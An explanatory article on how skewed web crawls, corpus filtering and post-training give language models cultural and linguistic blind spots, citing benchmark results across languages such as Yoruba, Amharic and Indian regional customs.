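# Cultural and linguistic skew in training data and the blind spots of language models

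## What is a blind spot in a language model, and how can training text cause one?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from billions or trillions of examples, mostly web pages, books and other writing that people produced for other purposes. Some languages, places and points of view make up a large part of that writing, while others barely appear in it. A blind spot is a subject, place, language or viewpoint that a model systematically lacks knowledge of, handles unreliably or leaves out, usually without signalling this to the user. For example, a model has a blind spot if it gives wrong dates for most of a country's public holidays, not just for one.

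### How a model learns from text

A language model learns from a collection of text called its training corpus. Software first cuts this text into tokens, the units a model processes, which are often whole words in English and shorter fragments in many other languages. Training then has two main stages, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field. During pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model receives stretches of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. Weeks or months of this produce a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

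In post-training, developers train the base model further on example answers, and then on ratings that reward some outputs and penalise others. Much of this material comes from annotators, people paid to write, label or rate text, though developers increasingly use machine-generated text too. Annotators' own tastes enter the model this way, but Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that the managers and clients who commission the work often choose which values it should put first.

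A corpus is skewed when it differs greatly from the population or range of views that people take it to represent. A claim of skew is unclear unless it says what the corpus is being compared with, because a corpus can closely match the public web and still represent the world's population poorly.

### Four kinds of blind spot

The simplest kind of blind spot is a missing fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

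A model gives a default answer when a question names no country, culture or language variety. That answer is a blind spot if it assumes one culture. For example, someone in Nairobi might ask when tax returns are due and get the American deadline, with no mention of America. This mistake is harder to catch than a made-up fact, such as an invented birthday, because the deadline is correct in the United States.

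Models can also be less reliable in some languages than in others. A parent asking about a child's fever might get sound advice in English but a muddled answer in Amharic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a general decline of this sort in languages with less training text. This problem is separate from missing facts. *Do You Know About My Nation?*, a 2025 comparison of models up to GPT-4, found that models often had better factual knowledge of China, India and Japan than of Germany or Spain, but performed poorly in Chinese and Hindi.

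Finally, a model may avoid some subjects. A student who asks about a massacre that a government denies may get a polite refusal, or two bland sentences and a change of topic. This can happen because censors or filters removed the subject from the corpus before training, or because the examples and ratings used in post-training taught the model to decline, and the student can't tell which from the response.

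### The bride's dress: a worked example

Suppose a training corpus has 1,000 sentences about the colour of a bride's dress. (All the numbers here are invented.) The dress is white in 900 of them, red in 80 and some other colour in 20. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives white a probability of 90%, red 8% and the other colours together 2%.

Pretraining pushes a model towards these figures because of how it scores predictions. The penalty for each sentence is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the colour that followed. With probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, the average penalty is 0.54. Raising white to 99% and cutting the others to 0.8% and 0.2% slightly reduces the penalty on each white dress but greatly increases it on the other hundred, so the average rises to 0.75. The true proportions give the lowest possible average penalty.

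The 90% figure is therefore accurate about the text, but it is inaccurate about brides if most of the people who wrote the 1,000 sentences lived in a handful of rich countries.

A second distortion can arise when the model chooses a word. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, about 90 users in 100 read "white" and eight read "red". If it always takes the most likely word, every user reads "white", and the hundred sentences about other dresses have no effect on the output. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) states the principle with a different figure: if a continuation is correct in 45% of contexts, a model should write it 45% of the time, and always writing it over-represents it.

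Real models come close to the extreme case. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and 95% of the answers to that prompt were "oak". Parikh requested that words be drawn at random, so a rule of always picking the likeliest word cannot be the whole explanation. In three families of open models whose intermediate versions are public, the largest single shift towards the common answer came with training on example answers, an early step in post-training. Training can therefore push the common answer's probability from 90% towards 100% before any rule picks a word.

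The arithmetic shouldn't be taken too literally, because in the same census a word's overall frequency was a poor guide to which answer dominated. The winning answer was the most common word in general text in only 14 of 96 categories. If the models had drawn their answers in proportion to word frequency, the winner would have taken 12% on average, but it took 63%. The bride example still holds because it counts how often a word follows a particular phrase, which is a finer measure than how often the word occurs overall.

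Now put a country in the question. Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 sentences mention India, and that in those 60 the dress is red 45 times, white 10 times and another colour five times. For a question about a bride in India, the relevant total is 60 instead of 1,000, and red rises from 8% to 75%. The corpus is the same as before. (A real model keeps no such table of sentences, only numerical patterns that approximate one.)

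*WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's account of an early system that searched the web before answering, gives a real example. The researchers collected 64 answers to the question "What does a wedding look like?" Twenty included the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture (two Croatian, one Indian, one Vietnamese). When asked specifically about a Vietnamese wedding, the system usually described one, so it had the information but rarely used it to answer the general question. The researchers listed pretraining data as one possible influence, along with search results, their contractors and their own team.

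Models' defaults are not always American. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested which units of measurement models choose. When the conversation gave no clue to the user's country, many answers included no guess, but the most common guess was the United States. The same models preferred metric units, even though a search of large web corpora found that about 70% of the units of speed were imperial. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) likewise found that metaphors written for no stated culture were closer to American ones for some concepts but not for others.

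Naming a country can be a powerful correction, but it does not always work. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) audited three models' leanings between individualist and collectivist values and found that stating a country substantially shifted the answers of all three. Miao and colleagues found that a plain "I am from" statement narrowed the gap between identifying a user's country and using its units, but one model, Llama, still failed to connect the two.

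The correction also depends on having enough sentences about the country. Suppose a small country appears in only two of the 1,000 sentences, both from one travel blog about a hotel wedding where the bride wore white. White's share for that country is then 100%, based on a single wedding. A third sentence, about a red dress, would lower it to 67%. If the country appears in none of the sentences, the prediction has to rest on patterns from sentences about other places, where white dominates. Naming the country in the prompt then produces an answer that sounds local but is based on those other places.

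Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that when facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a base model's error rate should be at least the share of those facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They also explain why models give wrong answers without warning. Most tests of language models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Developers tune their models to do well on such tests.

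Language models can fail on questions about regional customs even when the prompt names the region. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked eight leading models about everyday customs in India, naming the region each time, as in "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?" Depending on the model, between 13.4% and 20.9% of the answers were fully correct. Most of the rest were partly right, which suggests that the models have broad knowledge of Indian customs but limited knowledge of regional ones. Scarce training text is a plausible cause, though the scores alone cannot prove it.

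### Language, culture, nation and institution

For convenience, the bride example treated "India" as one place with one set of customs, and much of the research on blind spots simplifies in the same way. Four things need to be distinguished.

A language is a means of communication that many peoples may share. Culture is harder to define. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition of culture as a process in which people continually create and dispute social meaning through practices and institutions. A nation here is a state with borders and laws. An institution is an organisation, such as a ministry, news agency or company, that can write, select or suppress text in several languages and countries at once.

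People who share a language can come from many cultures. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a medical question in Spanish, which might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. These people differ in their beliefs about health and in the treatment they can get. Training a model on more Spanish text from Madrid would do little to improve its answers for people in Oaxaca.

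A single country can contain many languages and cultures. India has 22 official languages, each with regional and social varieties. Madhusudan and colleagues asked people in five regions of India about daily life. Of the 132 questions that had a consensus answer within every region, all five regions agreed on only 52 (39.4%). When asked about games at harvest festivals, for example, people in the south named the bull-taming sport *jallikattu*, while people in central India named kite flying. With five participants per region, the exact percentage is uncertain, but a few odd answers can't explain such wide disagreement. A model can therefore default to the answers of some regions within a country. When the question named no region, the eight models tested favoured answers from northern and central India.

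A language model can lack local knowledge even about its developer's home or target market. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) found that Exaone, a model specialised for Korean, wrongly suggested that guests at a Korean wedding should wear traditional dress.

Researchers know that these distinctions matter, but they mostly use language or country as a stand-in for culture because both are easier to record. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of studies in this field, found that 72.8% used language as their main stand-in and 22.2% used a country or region. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) objects to using countries this way because states are political constructions, shaped by migration and colonial history. It criticises one test that groups Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*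 (2026) takes the milder position that such stand-ins are useful but capture culture only partially. This position seems right, provided that results about Arabic are not reported as results about "Arab culture".

### Where the concern came from

Researchers worried about treating a narrow sample as representative of humanity before language models existed. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, raised this concern about psychology, where 96% of research subjects in leading journals came from countries with 12% of the world's population. They called these societies WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Their review of comparative studies, on topics from visual illusions to fairness, found that people from such societies were often outliers, and so a poor basis for claims about people in general. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in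 *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, agreed with the criticism of sampling but argued that some of the differences might arise because participants understood the experiments differently. The same caution applies when researchers give a language model a translated questionnaire.

A decade later, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) took up the question in language technology. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes by the digital text and datasets available for each. The bottom class held 88% of the languages, with around a billion speakers and almost no usable data. The top class held seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. The number of speakers explained little of the gap. The paper opens with two unnamed national languages, one with 29 million native speakers and two million Wikipedia articles,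 the other with 18 million speakers and 5,500 articles.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) challenged the idea that a large enough crawl of the web would represent a diverse range of people. They argued that internet access is uneven, harassment drives some people off the big sites, and crawling and filtering further narrow whose writing is included. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned from pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were under 30. More text from the same sources would have enlarged that corpus without making its authors more varied.

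By 2026, Ziems and colleagues were describing training data as predominantly from WEIRD societies, the psychologists' acronym for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Plum and colleagues write that, as a result, a model's training text is far more likely to mention Christmas than Diwali, and New York than Nairobi.

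## What do current models get wrong about other languages and places?

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest publicly available model, answers exam questions almost as well in Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria, as in English. In 2024 leading models did far worse in Yoruba. There is less evidence of progress on other blind spots. Models still make mistakes about daily life in particular places, and when a question names no culture, the models that researchers have tested lean towards Britain and the United States.

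### The same questions in many languages

The usual way to compare a model's performance across languages is to translate one exam into all of them. A common choice is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from algebra to law. One version, Global-MMLU, covers 42 languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a guidance page for customers, lists each model's results on translated MMLU questions as a percentage of its English score. A figure of 98.5% for Yoruba therefore means the model gets 985 questions right in Yoruba for every 1,000 it gets right in English.

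Anthropic published similar figures for its older models, which give a rough idea of the change. Haiku is the company's small, cheap model, Opus is a large one, and Fable is more capable than Opus.

| Language | Haiku 4.5 (older) | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 4.1 (older) | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 96.4% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Hindi | 92.4% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
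| Bengali | 90.4% | 95.4% | 95.7% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| Swahili | 78.3% | 94.0% | 89.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 52.7% | 87.0% | 80.3% | 96.3% | 98.5% |

The comparison is rough because the older scores came from a different translation of MMLU, which Anthropic says professional translators produced in 14 languages. But Haiku's Spanish score rose by less than two points while its Yoruba score rose by 34, and a new translation is unlikely to explain all of that difference.

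Results from another developer show how much worse models used to be in these languages. In 2024 OpenAI tested its models on school science questions in five African languages. GPT-4o, then its leading model, got 94.8% right in English, 71.4% in Amharic and 65.8% in Yoruba. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo got 6.1% in Amharic. Random guessing on four-option questions would get about 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

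Expressing a model's score in another language as a percentage of its English score can understate how many more mistakes it makes. Suppose, for illustration, that a small model answers 90% of questions correctly in English. If it keeps 87% of that score in Yoruba, its accuracy falls to about 78%, and its mistakes rise from 10 in every 100 questions to 22. If Fable 5.2 scored 95% in English, its mistakes would rise only from 5 to 6.4. How much accuracy a Yoruba speaker loses now depends heavily on which model they use, and Anthropic advises customers to weigh multilingual quality against cost and speed when choosing a model.

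Anthropic ran these tests on its own models at the highest effort setting, which gives a model the most room to reason before it answers. A quick reply in ordinary use may be worse. The company also lists only 15 of the 42 languages. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report released with the model, gives an average of 94.0% across all 42, including Igbo and Chichewa, but no scores for individual languages. One language could score 50% and the average would still be 94% if the other 41 scored about 95%.

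Most languages are missing from these exams. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025), a public leaderboard that updates itself, tests translation, question answering, mathematics and reasoning in up to 200 languages, about 3% of the nearly 7,000 in use.

The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, published in August 2026, charts the number of speakers of each language against the number of web addresses in it. English has nearly half of all web addresses, while some languages of poorer countries have hundreds of millions of speakers but far too few addresses for that many people. The article concludes that models often lack accuracy where they could matter most. That may be right, but the chart includes no test of any model. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, make the same argument at greater length and cite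 a 2024 study for it. Anthropic's scores for Swahili and Yoruba suggest that a shortage of web text no longer leads to poor exam results in a language, at least in the largest models. But governments still have difficulty supporting local languages, which the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* counts among the central barriers to public-facing AI services, especially in poorer countries.

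A model can also score well on average and still have serious weak points. Researchers at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, with colleagues elsewhere, built an automatic method for finding them. According to MBZUAI's *New method reveals major cross-lingual gaps in language models*, most models did 50% worse than in English across languages that included Amharic, Bengali and Zulu. Accuracy fell by nearly 60% in Chinese, which has an enormous supply of text. Because the method looks for failures, these figures don't estimate how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

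Safety training can also be less effective in some languages than in others. Public bodies from several countries examined this problem together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026).

### What a translated exam can hide

Suppose an American exam includes a question about which constitutional amendment protects freedom of speech, and a translator puts it into Yoruba. The answer is still the First Amendment, because the question is still about the United States. A model that can read Yoruba and has learned American civics from English text can answer correctly. A Yoruba speaker in Lagos is more likely to need section 39 of Nigeria's constitution, which protects freedom of expression there, but the translated exam doesn't cover it. A model that can't answer questions about section 39 could therefore score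 the same on the exam in Yoruba as in English.

MMLU and similar exams carry traces of where they came from. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, searched 11 English-language test sets for spellings, date formats, clock times and units of measurement typical of American or other usage. American forms made up between 62.4% and 94.4% of the matches, depending on the test set. About a quarter of MMLU's questions contained at least one match, and American forms in MMLU still outnumbered the others two to one when the researchers excluded spelling. Without spelling, however, the American majority disappeared in three of the 11 sets, including one of medical questions. These are also only surface signs, since a question about miles per hour can still test arithmetic well in Nairobi.

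Nayeem and Rafiei examined 16 test sets, including five that pair images with text. The documentation for each set described where the material came from but not which users the scores were supposed to represent.

Scoring rules can penalise correct answers. Nayeem and Rafiei took correct answers to DROP, a reading test, and changed only the spelling, date format or time format. The official exact-match score fell from 100% to 33.3%. The sample was small, so the drop could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 92 points, but even a 36-point drop would be a significant penalty for a model that writes dates in the British way.

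### Local facts and customs

Tests written for a particular place avoid questions about US subjects such as the First Amendment. MILU covers ten Indian languages and English and asks about subjects such as Indian history, festivals and law. Anthropic reports average MILU scores of 93.0% for Fable 5.1, 92.9% for Fable 5 and 89.3% for the cheaper Sonnet 5. OpenAI worked with subject experts to build its own test, IndQA, which covers 12 languages and ten areas of knowledge.

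Older models did worse on a broader test of this kind. ALM Bench has 22,000 questions in 100 languages about cultures around the world, and many require the model to interpret a picture. MBZUAI's *Cultural inclusivity in AI* (2025) presents it as a response to models that work well in only a few languages. Middle East AI News' *New benchmark challenges inclusivity of global AI language models* reported that GPT-4o scored 78.8% and open models 51.8%. The difference between 78.8% and MILU's 93.0% isn't evidence of progress, since the two tests share neither questions nor languages.

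The 93.0% score on MILU is far higher than the 20.9% that the best model scored on Madhusudan and colleagues' questions about regional customs. The models were different and the marking was strict, but the difference in questions probably explains more of the gap. MILU draws largely on public examinations, so textbooks and study guides already contain the answers. Few people write down what neighbours in South India usually give to new parents. A model can therefore do very well on the parts of a culture that exams cover and poorly on everyday customs that are rarely recorded.

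Models also fail to use local facts that they can supply when asked directly. The best evidence comes from TALES, a study by Bhagat and colleagues that Rathore (2026) summarises in *Which India Survives Translation?*. In the study, 108 annotators from 71 regions of India checked 540 model-written stories about Indian characters and settings, and found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of them. Yet when asked directly about the same cultural material, the models answered correctly about 77% of the time in English and 60% in Indian languages.

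A story with ten local details, each with an 81% chance of being right, has an 88% chance of containing at least one mistake, so the 88% figure doesn't mean that most details were wrong. The contrast with the direct questions matters more, because it suggests that adding facts to a model would fix only some of the stories.

In a study of their own, Rathore tested whether models blend three distinct traditions into one generic Indian story: the epic of Pabuji, which performer-priests sing in Rajasthan; classical Tamil Sangam poetry; and Bengali folk tales. Rathore asked Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini for 54 short retellings and used software to score how closely their meaning matched authentic texts, with 1 being a perfect match. Both models' retellings were closer to the right tradition than to the other two. Claude's Tamil pieces, for instance, scored 0.60 against Tamil poetry and 0.41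 against the rest.

Rathore nevertheless sees partial flattening, since each model's average output for one tradition had a similarity score between 0.52 and 0.66 with its average output for another. That evidence is weak because averages of several stories resemble each other more than single stories do, so a fairly high score is expected.

Surprisingly, asking in the regional language made the match worse. For Bengali tales, the score fell from 0.67 with English prompts to 0.39 with Bengali ones, and for the Pabuji epic it fell from 0.73 to 0.47 when Rathore asked in Hindi. Part of this drop may come from the measurement, because the authentic texts were English translations and the scoring software was trained mostly on English and other languages with plentiful data. Rathore acknowledges that a faithful story in Bengali would probably have scored lower anyway. In TALES, which did not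 rely on such software, models also answered direct questions less accurately in Indian languages.

Flattening is much clearer in plots. Rathore also describes a study in which Rettberg and Wigers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, write 11,800 stories for 236 nationalities. Nearly all had the same plot, in which someone settles a minor local problem by reconnecting with tradition.

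### Defaults when nobody names a culture

A test with right and wrong answers can't measure a model's default, because the default may be correct for somebody. In *DiSCo*, Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote questions where every option is a good answer. They started from BLEnD, a collection of questions about everyday life in different countries, and removed the country from each one. Such a question might ask what to cook for a family gathering and offer a dish from each of four cultures. The test has 304 questions about food, family and leisure, with options from 12 countries and regions.

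The researchers asked six models each question four times, reordering the options so that a tendency to choose the first one would not distort the result. For each culture, they divided the number of times a model chose its option by the number of times that option appeared. They then scaled the 12 results to add up to 100%, so a model that favored no culture would give each one 8.3%.

On average, the six models gave Britain 18.2% of their choices and the United States 17.0%, so two of the 12 cultures received about 35%. China, South Korea and Spain each received slightly more than an even share, at between 9% and 10%. Assam, in north-eastern India, received 4.7%, and Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria 3.0% each. DeepSeek V3.2, which a Chinese company built, had the most uneven choices of the six, so the pattern was not confined to American models.

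An even split is a baseline for comparison and not necessarily the ideal. All the questions were in English, so a model that has to guess where the user lives has some reason to favour Britain or America. That reason is weaker once the user has given a location.

Arora and colleagues tested this by adding a line that named the user's location. Each model then chose the matching option between 43% and 57% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Adding that the user wanted something familiar and locally appropriate raised the range to between 50% and 66%. Even with both lines, the models did worst on the cultures they rarely choose by default, missing the Northern Nigerian option 59% of the time, the Ethiopian one 52% and the Assamese one 45%.

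Prompting also widened the gap between cultures. Before any prompting, the average share for Britain, the United States, China and South Korea was 10 to 12 points higher than for Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria and Assam. With both lines added, the gap was 15 to 19 points, and it grew in all six models. Naming the location still raised the choice of Northern Nigerian options by 25 to 37 points on the researchers' own measure, so they overstate the case when they summarise the gains for such cultures as "near-zero". A Nigerian user benefits from stating a location, but still gets a suitable answer less often than a British user.

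In a final test, the researchers supplied a cultural fact about each of the four options and gave no location. The models' choices hardly changed. Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that the leaning is deeply rooted, because each culture now had equal space in the prompt. But nothing in the prompt about the user favored a different option, so the test with locations is much better evidence.

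It is unclear whether defaults have become more balanced over time, because nobody has run DiSCo on successive versions of one model, and the six models tested did not include the most capable ones of late 2026. But the results give little reason to expect that the problem will disappear as models improve. DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, a large model from Meta, followed the location most reliably but also had the strongest default leanings. Gemma 3n E4B, a Google model small enough to run on a phone, made the least uneven choices.

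Defaults affect style as well as content. When a user asks for more professional English, the model must apply some group's standard of what sounds professional. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, collected emails, social media posts and news articles in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. They asked five small open models to make the texts more professional and grammatical, then checked which of 108 regional expressions remained. The models removed 37.1% of the distinctive vocabulary, 56.3% of the distinctive grammar and 71.5% of the markers of politeness. For example, "Respected Sir" became "Hello", and "Kindly do the needful" became "Please complete the task".

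Some of these changes are what the user asked for, since many editors would correct "discuss about" to "discuss". The loss of politeness is harder to defend, because "kindly" is grammatical in every variety of English and can signal respect for a superior in an Indian office. An instruction to preserve regional expressions reduced the losses by only 29%.

Navneet and colleagues also report a much lower overall figure, about 10% of regional expressions erased. That average seems to include texts that had none to lose, since the collection held only 624 expressions across 1,490 texts. When asked for professional English, the models removed 53.1% of the expressions. The study used software to count them, and no speakers of the three varieties judged the results. The models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may behave differently.

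People's writing can shift in the same direction even when a model only makes suggestions. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, which Rathore also describes, Indian and American participants wrote about cultural topics with the same autocomplete tool. The similarity between the two groups' writing rose from 0.48 to 0.54, almost entirely because the Indian participants' writing became more American.

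## Where does the training text come from, and what does filtering take out?

Much of the text in language models' training corpora comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies web pages and gives the copies away. A little over 40% of those pages are in English, but English often makes up 70% to 90% of the corpora that developers assemble from such material. Much of the skew towards English therefore arises after the crawl, when developers choose what to keep.

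### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl publishes a new crawl about once a month, and the November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages. According to Common Crawl's overview of its history, at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its archive. More than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from Common Crawl. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also run their own crawlers, so their newest models may be trained on different text.

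Common Crawl's main crawl engineer, interviewed by Baack (2024) for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, said the common description of the archive as a copy of the internet is "absolutely not true". Nobody knows how many pages the web has, so the crawler needs a rule for deciding which ones to fetch.

Since 2017 that rule has been based mainly on harmonic centrality, a score for how few links it takes to reach a site from the rest of the web. A site gains one point for every site that links to it directly, half a point for every site two links away, a third for every site three links away, and so on. In symbols, the score of site *x* is the sum of 1/*d*(*y*, *x*) over all other sites *y*, where *d*(*y*, *x*) is the smallest number of links from *y* to *x*. The crawler is more likely to visit a site with a higher score, and it fetches more of that site's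 pages.

Suppose that 10,000 sites link to a large encyclopedia, and the encyclopedia links to a small museum. The museum gets one point for that link and half a point for each of the 10,000 sites that link to the encyclopedia, for a total of 5,001. A news site in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, has links from 50 local blogs that no other sites link to, so it scores 50. The formula treats all sites equally, but the one link from the encyclopedia adds about a hundred times as many points as the 50 links from blogs. If a community's sites link mostly to each other, they will score low however many readers they have. Baack concludes that this automated selection makes text from digitally marginalised communities less likely to enter the archive.

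Common Crawl uses the rule because its staff find that harmonic centrality keeps out spam better than other measures of importance. Its director expects that a crawl ten times larger would mostly add junk. But highly ranked sites tend to have fewer pages in the archive than their rank would suggest, because the crawler visits each server slowly to avoid overloading it, according to the notes that accompany Common Crawl's statistics on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets.

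Common Crawl's location also affects which languages it collects. All of its equipment is in the United States, and Baack notes that multilingual sites tend to send English pages by default. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) reports that 33.7% of the million most visited sites are multilingual, with an average of seven languages each. If the crawler receives only the English version of such a site, it misses six other languages on average.

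Web addresses give a rough idea of where pages come from. In Common Crawl's official statistics, addresses with African country endings, such as .ng for Nigeria, account for 0.61% of pages in 2026, up from 0.03% in 2009. Asian endings account for 8.89% in 2026 and European endings for 29.70%. The African figure understates African writing, because sites anywhere can use .com, and .com and .net together account for 45% of pages.

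The same table shows how much the mix can depend on the crawler. Britain's .uk addresses fell from 1.75% of pages in 2022 to 0.77% in 2023, then rose to 2.09% in 2024, and Brazil's and Australia's addresses showed the same pattern. A change in the crawl is a more likely explanation than publishers in all three countries halving their output for one year. A corpus built mainly from 2023 pages would contain less from these countries even if people there had written as much as usual.

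### Which languages the archive contains

Common Crawl runs a program called CLD2 on each page and records the main language it detects. In January 2025, 43.4% of pages were mainly in English, 6.1% in Russian and 5.6% in German. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, used a different program on a sample of 100,000 documents longer than 1,000 characters and found 43.0% English, 9.8% Russian, 6.4% German, 5.1% each for French and Spanish, 4.2% Japanese and 4.1% Chinese. The English figures are close, but the Russian share is higher in the second count, perhaps because it excluded shorter documents.

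Languages with tens of millions of speakers can be almost absent from Common Crawl. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, a report compiled by software from Common Crawl's official table for August 2026, lists 122 language codes that each account for less than 0.1% of pages. The page shares come from the table, but the speaker total is a preliminary estimate. Gujarati, with about 65 million native speakers, had 0.0127% of pages, and Amharic, with about 35 million, had 0.0046%. In a crawl of 2.14 billion pages, that is roughly 270,000 pages in Gujarati, or one for every 240 speakers, and 100,000 in Amharic, or one for every 350. English has about two pages for every native speaker. CLD2 recognises only 160 languages, so thousands of others don't appear in the table.

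English is no more common in Common Crawl than on websites generally. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* put English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found a similar share, 50.5%, among the million most visited sites, and judged that Common Crawl's mix of languages resembled the web's, apart from an excess of German. The archive is heavily skewed towards English only relative to the world's population.

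Common Crawl is trying to change this. Its executive director, Skrenta (2026), says in *Common Crawl Foundation* that the dataset should represent language, community and culture. Vaughan, one of its engineers, reports that 67 volunteers have helped add more than 4,700 non-English addresses to the list from which crawls start. That is a tiny number compared with two billion pages, but each address can lead the crawler to many others.

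### The English share of finished corpora

Developers' corpora have contained a far higher share of English than Common Crawl does. According to the two best-known disclosures, cited in *MEXA* (2024), English made up more than 92% of the training text for GPT-3 and 89.70% for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Russian, the second most common language in Common Crawl, made up about 0.2% of Llama 2's text. One reason is that the most popular filtered versions of Common Crawl keep only English pages.

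Few developers have published such figures since, so Takase and Honda estimated them from text that models generate without a prompt. They gave each model only the marker that opens a document, let it generate 1,000 tokens and repeated this 100,000 times. They then labelled each passage with a language identifier and used each language's share of the passages as the estimate of its share of the corpus. The idea is that a base model imitates its training text, so one trained on 20% Chinese text should begin about 20% of its passages in Chinese.

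| Model | Developer's country | English | Largest other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | United States | 92.3% | Chinese, 2.6% |
| Gemma 3 | United States | 74.9% | Spanish, 6.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | China | 77.7% | Chinese, 16.2% |
| Qwen 3 | China | 73.4% | Chinese, 22.8% |
| Sarashina2.2 | Japan | 73.7% | Japanese, 21.3% |
| LLM-jp-3 | Japan | 63.4% | Japanese, 36.4% |

On these estimates, English made up most of the training text even for developers in China and Japan. The broad pattern is believable, but the exact percentages are unreliable. Takase and Honda checked their method against models with known training text and found correlations between 0.61 and 0.80, but those correlations compare only the order of the languages. A method that put English at 60% when its true share was 90% could still get a perfect score if it ranked every language correctly.

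The method is also weak for small languages. If a model's training mix matched Common Crawl exactly, about five of its 100,000 passages would be in Amharic, and chance or a few labelling errors could easily double that number or reduce it to zero. Takase and Honda used only base models because agreement with the known figures fell to about 0.6 for versions of Llama 2 with further training. The method therefore can't be used on models that companies offer to the public only as finished assistants. A count of languages doesn't show which varieties of a language a corpus contains, since a page with "colour" and a page with "color" both count as English.

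### What each filter removes

Raw web text contains menus, error messages, advertising, pornography and abuse, so developers filter it before training. Four steps are common, though their order and details vary.

Most filtering begins by sorting pages by language, which software still does poorly on web text. For Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), volunteers labelled web text in 109 languages by hand to test such software. The best of eight programs scored 60 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing a language and labelling other text as that language (Common Crawl, 2026). Existing programs had labelled an English reference about the names of Nigerian states as Dagbani, a language of Ghana, and a list of French headings from a review as Maltese.

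These errors do the most damage to small languages. Suppose a crawl contains a million English pages and 1,000 in Dagbani, and the program mistakes one English page in every thousand for Dagbani. It then puts 1,000 English pages into the Dagbani collection, so at least half of the collection is wrong, even though the program identified 99.9% of the English pages correctly. For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2022) read samples of public multilingual corpora affected by such errors and found that some collections for smaller languages contained no usable text. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), a study of websites' descriptions of their own authors, found that language identification could also overlook English from some parts of the world.

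Developers then apply simple rules, such as a blocklist that removes every page containing a forbidden word. Google used a public list aimed mainly at pornography to filter C4, a corpus it made from one Common Crawl snapshot in 2019. Baack notes that the list also removed harmless text from gay and transgender communities. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, had already found that it disproportionately removed African American English.

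Other rules filter text by its form, and a rule that suits English may fail in other languages. One common rule keeps only lines that end with a punctuation mark. This would delete most Thai prose, because Thai writers don't normally put a full stop at the end of a sentence. Developers can set separate limits for each language, as they did for more than 1,000 languages in the FineWeb-2 corpus, but this takes a great deal of computing. *DCAD-2000* (2025) instead proposes measuring eight features of each document and discarding documents that look abnormal. This avoids fixed limits but can also discard good writing that looks abnormal.

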